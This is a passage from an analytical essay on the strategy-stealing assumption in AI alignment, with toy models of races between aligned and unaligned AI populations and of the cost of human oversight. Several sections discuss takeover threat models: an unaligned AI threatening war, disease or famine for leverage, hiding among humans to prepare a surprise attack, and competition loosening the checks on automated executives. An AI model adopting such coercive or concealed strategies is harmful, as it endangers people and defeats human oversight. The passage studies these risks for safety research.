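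Dai's objection matters less when success is easy to measure. A user can check a bank balance without understanding the trades behind it, much as shareholders do. The objection matters more for assets that the user can't value, such as a reputation, a strategic location or a technology that will take ten years to develop. Deference should therefore do fairly little harm to the user's chances in a contest to earn money and buy compute, beyond the effect of the human review itself. It could do much more harm in a contest for political or military advantage.

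### Threats that only one side can make

An unaligned AI could start a war, release a disease or cause a food shortage. Humans can't copy these strategies without harming themselves, while an AI doesn't need food and can't catch a disease. Threatening to do these things may be enough. In one of Christiano's examples, agents with 1% of the world's resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The agents who hold the other 99% can't credibly make the same threat. Christiano has no strong view on how serious this problem is.

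Christiano's general reply is that a majority doesn't have to copy a minority, because it can stop the minority instead. But the majority has to find the minority before it acts. One commenter compared the problem to a duel in which a gunfighter copies his opponent's strategy of shooting first, but only after seeing it. Someone defending Christiano would reply that both gunfighters could have chosen to shoot first from the beginning. However, an AI hiding among humans can prepare a surprise attack, and humans can't copy that strategy against an enemy they don't know exists. They would have to detect the AI first, so the removal hazard still matters even if the assumption holds for ordinary business.

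In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, Dai later described a game in which copying fails even though both players have the same options. Player A gets 3 points for winning, 2 if B wins and none if both lose. Player B gets 3 for winning and none otherwise. A moves first and can press a button, surrender, or pass the button to B, who then has the same options. Pressing the button gives the player who presses it a 60% chance of winning, with a 40% chance that both lose. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

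B would press the button, since 60% of 3 is more than 50% of 3. A's options are then worth:

| A's move | What happens | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| Press | A wins 60% of the time; otherwise both lose | 1.8 |
| Pass | B presses and wins 60% of the time; otherwise both lose | 1.2 |
| Surrender | B wins | 2.0 |

A surrenders, so B wins without taking any risk. A could copy B's willingness to press the button, but that isn't in A's interest.

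The result depends on how much A likes the world in which B wins. If B's victory were worth less than 1.8 points to A, A would press the button. Humans would probably value a paperclip maximiser's victory at close to zero. The game better describes two countries racing to build powerful AI, where the more cautious one would rather lose than risk a catastrophe for both.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the competitors would mostly be dividing a fixed total if alignment were almost completely solved and people cared mainly about long-run resources. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that could destroy everything it reached. Dai disagreed, arguing that the mere possibility of a destructive war gives an advantage to whoever is more willing to risk one.

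### Are good values themselves a handicap?

In his talk "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith asks whether good values could lose even if people solved alignment and every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. He distinguishes arms races from competition with "locusts", which want growth for its own sake, because people often confuse the two problems. Both sides in an arms race can agree to stop wasting money on weapons because both would benefit, but locusts have no reason to agree to grow more slowly.

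Other agents besides locusts have an advantage of this kind. An agent gives up some opportunities if it won't lie or steal, or if it rejects any strategy that involves a lot of suffering. An agent that cares what its successors value has to spend resources on keeping those values stable, and a rival that doesn't care can save those resources.

A toy model from Dai's exchange with Greenblatt shows how a race can waste resources without putting either side at a disadvantage. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each can burn resources from its half, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what each burns. If both want as many resources as possible at the end, each burns half of what it owns. They then split the second galaxy evenly and end up with 0.75 of a galaxy each. If they had agreed to split it without a race, they would have had 1 each.

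Now suppose that one player is a locust and burns everything it owns. The other player does best by burning about 0.21 of a galaxy and keeping 0.29. It then wins 29% of the second galaxy and ends up with 0.59 in total, while the locust has 0.71. If it copied the locust and burned everything too, their shares would be equal, but each would have only 0.5.

How much this matters depends on whether burning more resources wins more territory. Greenblatt thinks a tiny fraction of a civilisation's resources could launch enormous numbers of probes at nearly the maximum possible speed, so burning more would hardly help. By the standard formula for kinetic energy, a probe travelling at 99.99% of the speed of light needs about 3.3 times as much energy as one travelling at 99.9%, but covers only 0.09% more distance in the same time. Dai accepted that extra speed eventually stops being useful but replied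 that a civilisation could send more ships instead.

Carl Shulman argues that most values need not be much of a handicap. He imagines locusts racing against a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy people. The civilisation can expand at nearly full speed until it reaches the most distant galaxies available, and only then use its resources to create happiness. Its probes have to carry instructions about what to do later, but these might slow them by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, far less than random events such as collisions could set them back.

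This argument works because the reachable universe is finite. The expansion of space carries distant galaxies away too fast for anyone to reach. If there were always more territory ahead, the locusts would eventually surround rivals that were even a trillionth slower and take nearly everything beyond them. In the comments on Shulman's post, the economist Robin Hanson agreed that patient competitors could keep a large share, but noted that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience. Error-correcting codes could also prevent most accidental changes to the probes' goals over many generations.

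Carlsmith is less certain, partly because a galaxy also has to be defended. If attackers have the advantage in space, a civilisation would have to keep building weapons against locusts instead of using its resources for anything it valued. One reader of the talk gave an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage, and so estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith also admits to choosing locusts as the hardest case for the assumption. Nobody has to build a locust, but competition could make agents more like locusts if it rewards them for treating growth as an end in itself.

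Competition might also favour some values that people consider good. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge argues that kindness, friendship and anger at cheats evolved among humans because cooperation helped groups compete. A similar process could produce cooperative AIs. But Millidge expects this only under certain conditions, including that the agents are roughly equal in power, deal with each other repeatedly and lack the computing power to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them. Advanced AIs may not meet these conditions. Even if they did, humans might be too weak for AIs to have any reason to cooperate with them.

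### A one-off cost and a growth penalty

The long-run effect of spending 1% on people depends heavily on whether the spending is repeated and whether it grows with the population's resources. Suppose an aligned and an unaligned population each start with 100 units of resources and grow by 10% a year before any spending on people. The aligned population could spend 1 unit once, 1 unit every year, or 1% of its resources every year. In the last case, it grows by 9% a year. The table shows the aligned population's share of the combined resources in each case.

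| Spending on people | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit, once | 49.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| 1 unit every year | 48.4% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| 1% of resources every year | 47.7% | 28.6% | 1.0% |

A single loss leaves the aligned population permanently 1% smaller than its rival. A fixed yearly loss adds up to more, but it becomes a negligible share of the growing population. Losing 1 unit every year has the same long-run effect as losing 10 units at the start. If the aligned population instead loses a constant proportion each year, the ratio of its size to its rival's is multiplied by 1.09/1.10 every year and falls indefinitely.

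Keeping a fixed number of people alive would cost roughly the same each year, so a fast-growing economy could soon afford it easily. The cost of human review would grow more nearly in proportion to the economy, since more agents produce more work to check. Shulman's proposal to expand first and spend later replaces slower growth with a one-off cost, but owners can't safely postpone oversight the way they can postpone payouts. Over a long contest, a small permanent difference in oversight costs could therefore matter more than even a generous payment to humans at the end.

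### Starting shares, property and later agreements

A large head start makes a growth penalty much less urgent. If the aligned population starts with 99% of the resources and grows by 9% a year while its rival grows by 10%, it keeps more than half of them for about 500 years. The penalty also has a limited effect if growth eventually stops. Suppose both populations stop growing once the faster one reaches a billion times its starting size, which takes about 217 years. An aligned population that started with half of the resources would then have 12%, but one that started with 99% would still have 93%.

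These figures assume that nobody can take what someone else owns. If the faster-growing population could seize everything once it became twice as large as the other, an aligned population that started with half would lose everything after 76 years. If the aligned population instead faced a one-off cost of 1%, its rival would never become twice as large. Saving first and spending later also depends on secure property, because there is little point in building up resources that someone else will steal. If its property is secure, a population that falls to 1% of an enormous economy may still have plenty to live on.

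Later coordination could remove the growth penalty entirely. In the same example, if the majority taxed its rival's resources by about 1% a year, both would grow at roughly 9%. A government could also require all agents to pay for the same oversight. The majority would have to act together, unlike Christiano's 99 independent groups, and do so before it lost the power to enforce its rules. It would have centuries if the penalty were one percentage point a year, but about two decades at the 1.9-point monthly lead in the earlier growth accounting.

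Such an agreement may be easier to reach among a few governments than among thousands of companies. In an online debate, Shulman responded to a scenario in which each company loosens the checks on its automated chief executive because its competitors have. Shulman argued that a handful of powerful governments could stop this race, and would want to if their own AI advisers honestly told them that the race would kill them. This works only if the advisers are aligned well enough to give that warning and the governments can still act on it.

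Locusts would never agree to slow down, so people would have to prevent anyone from creating them or stop them while they were still small. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a lot of this kind of control, but worries that it could lead to tyranny or leave no room for experiment and growth.
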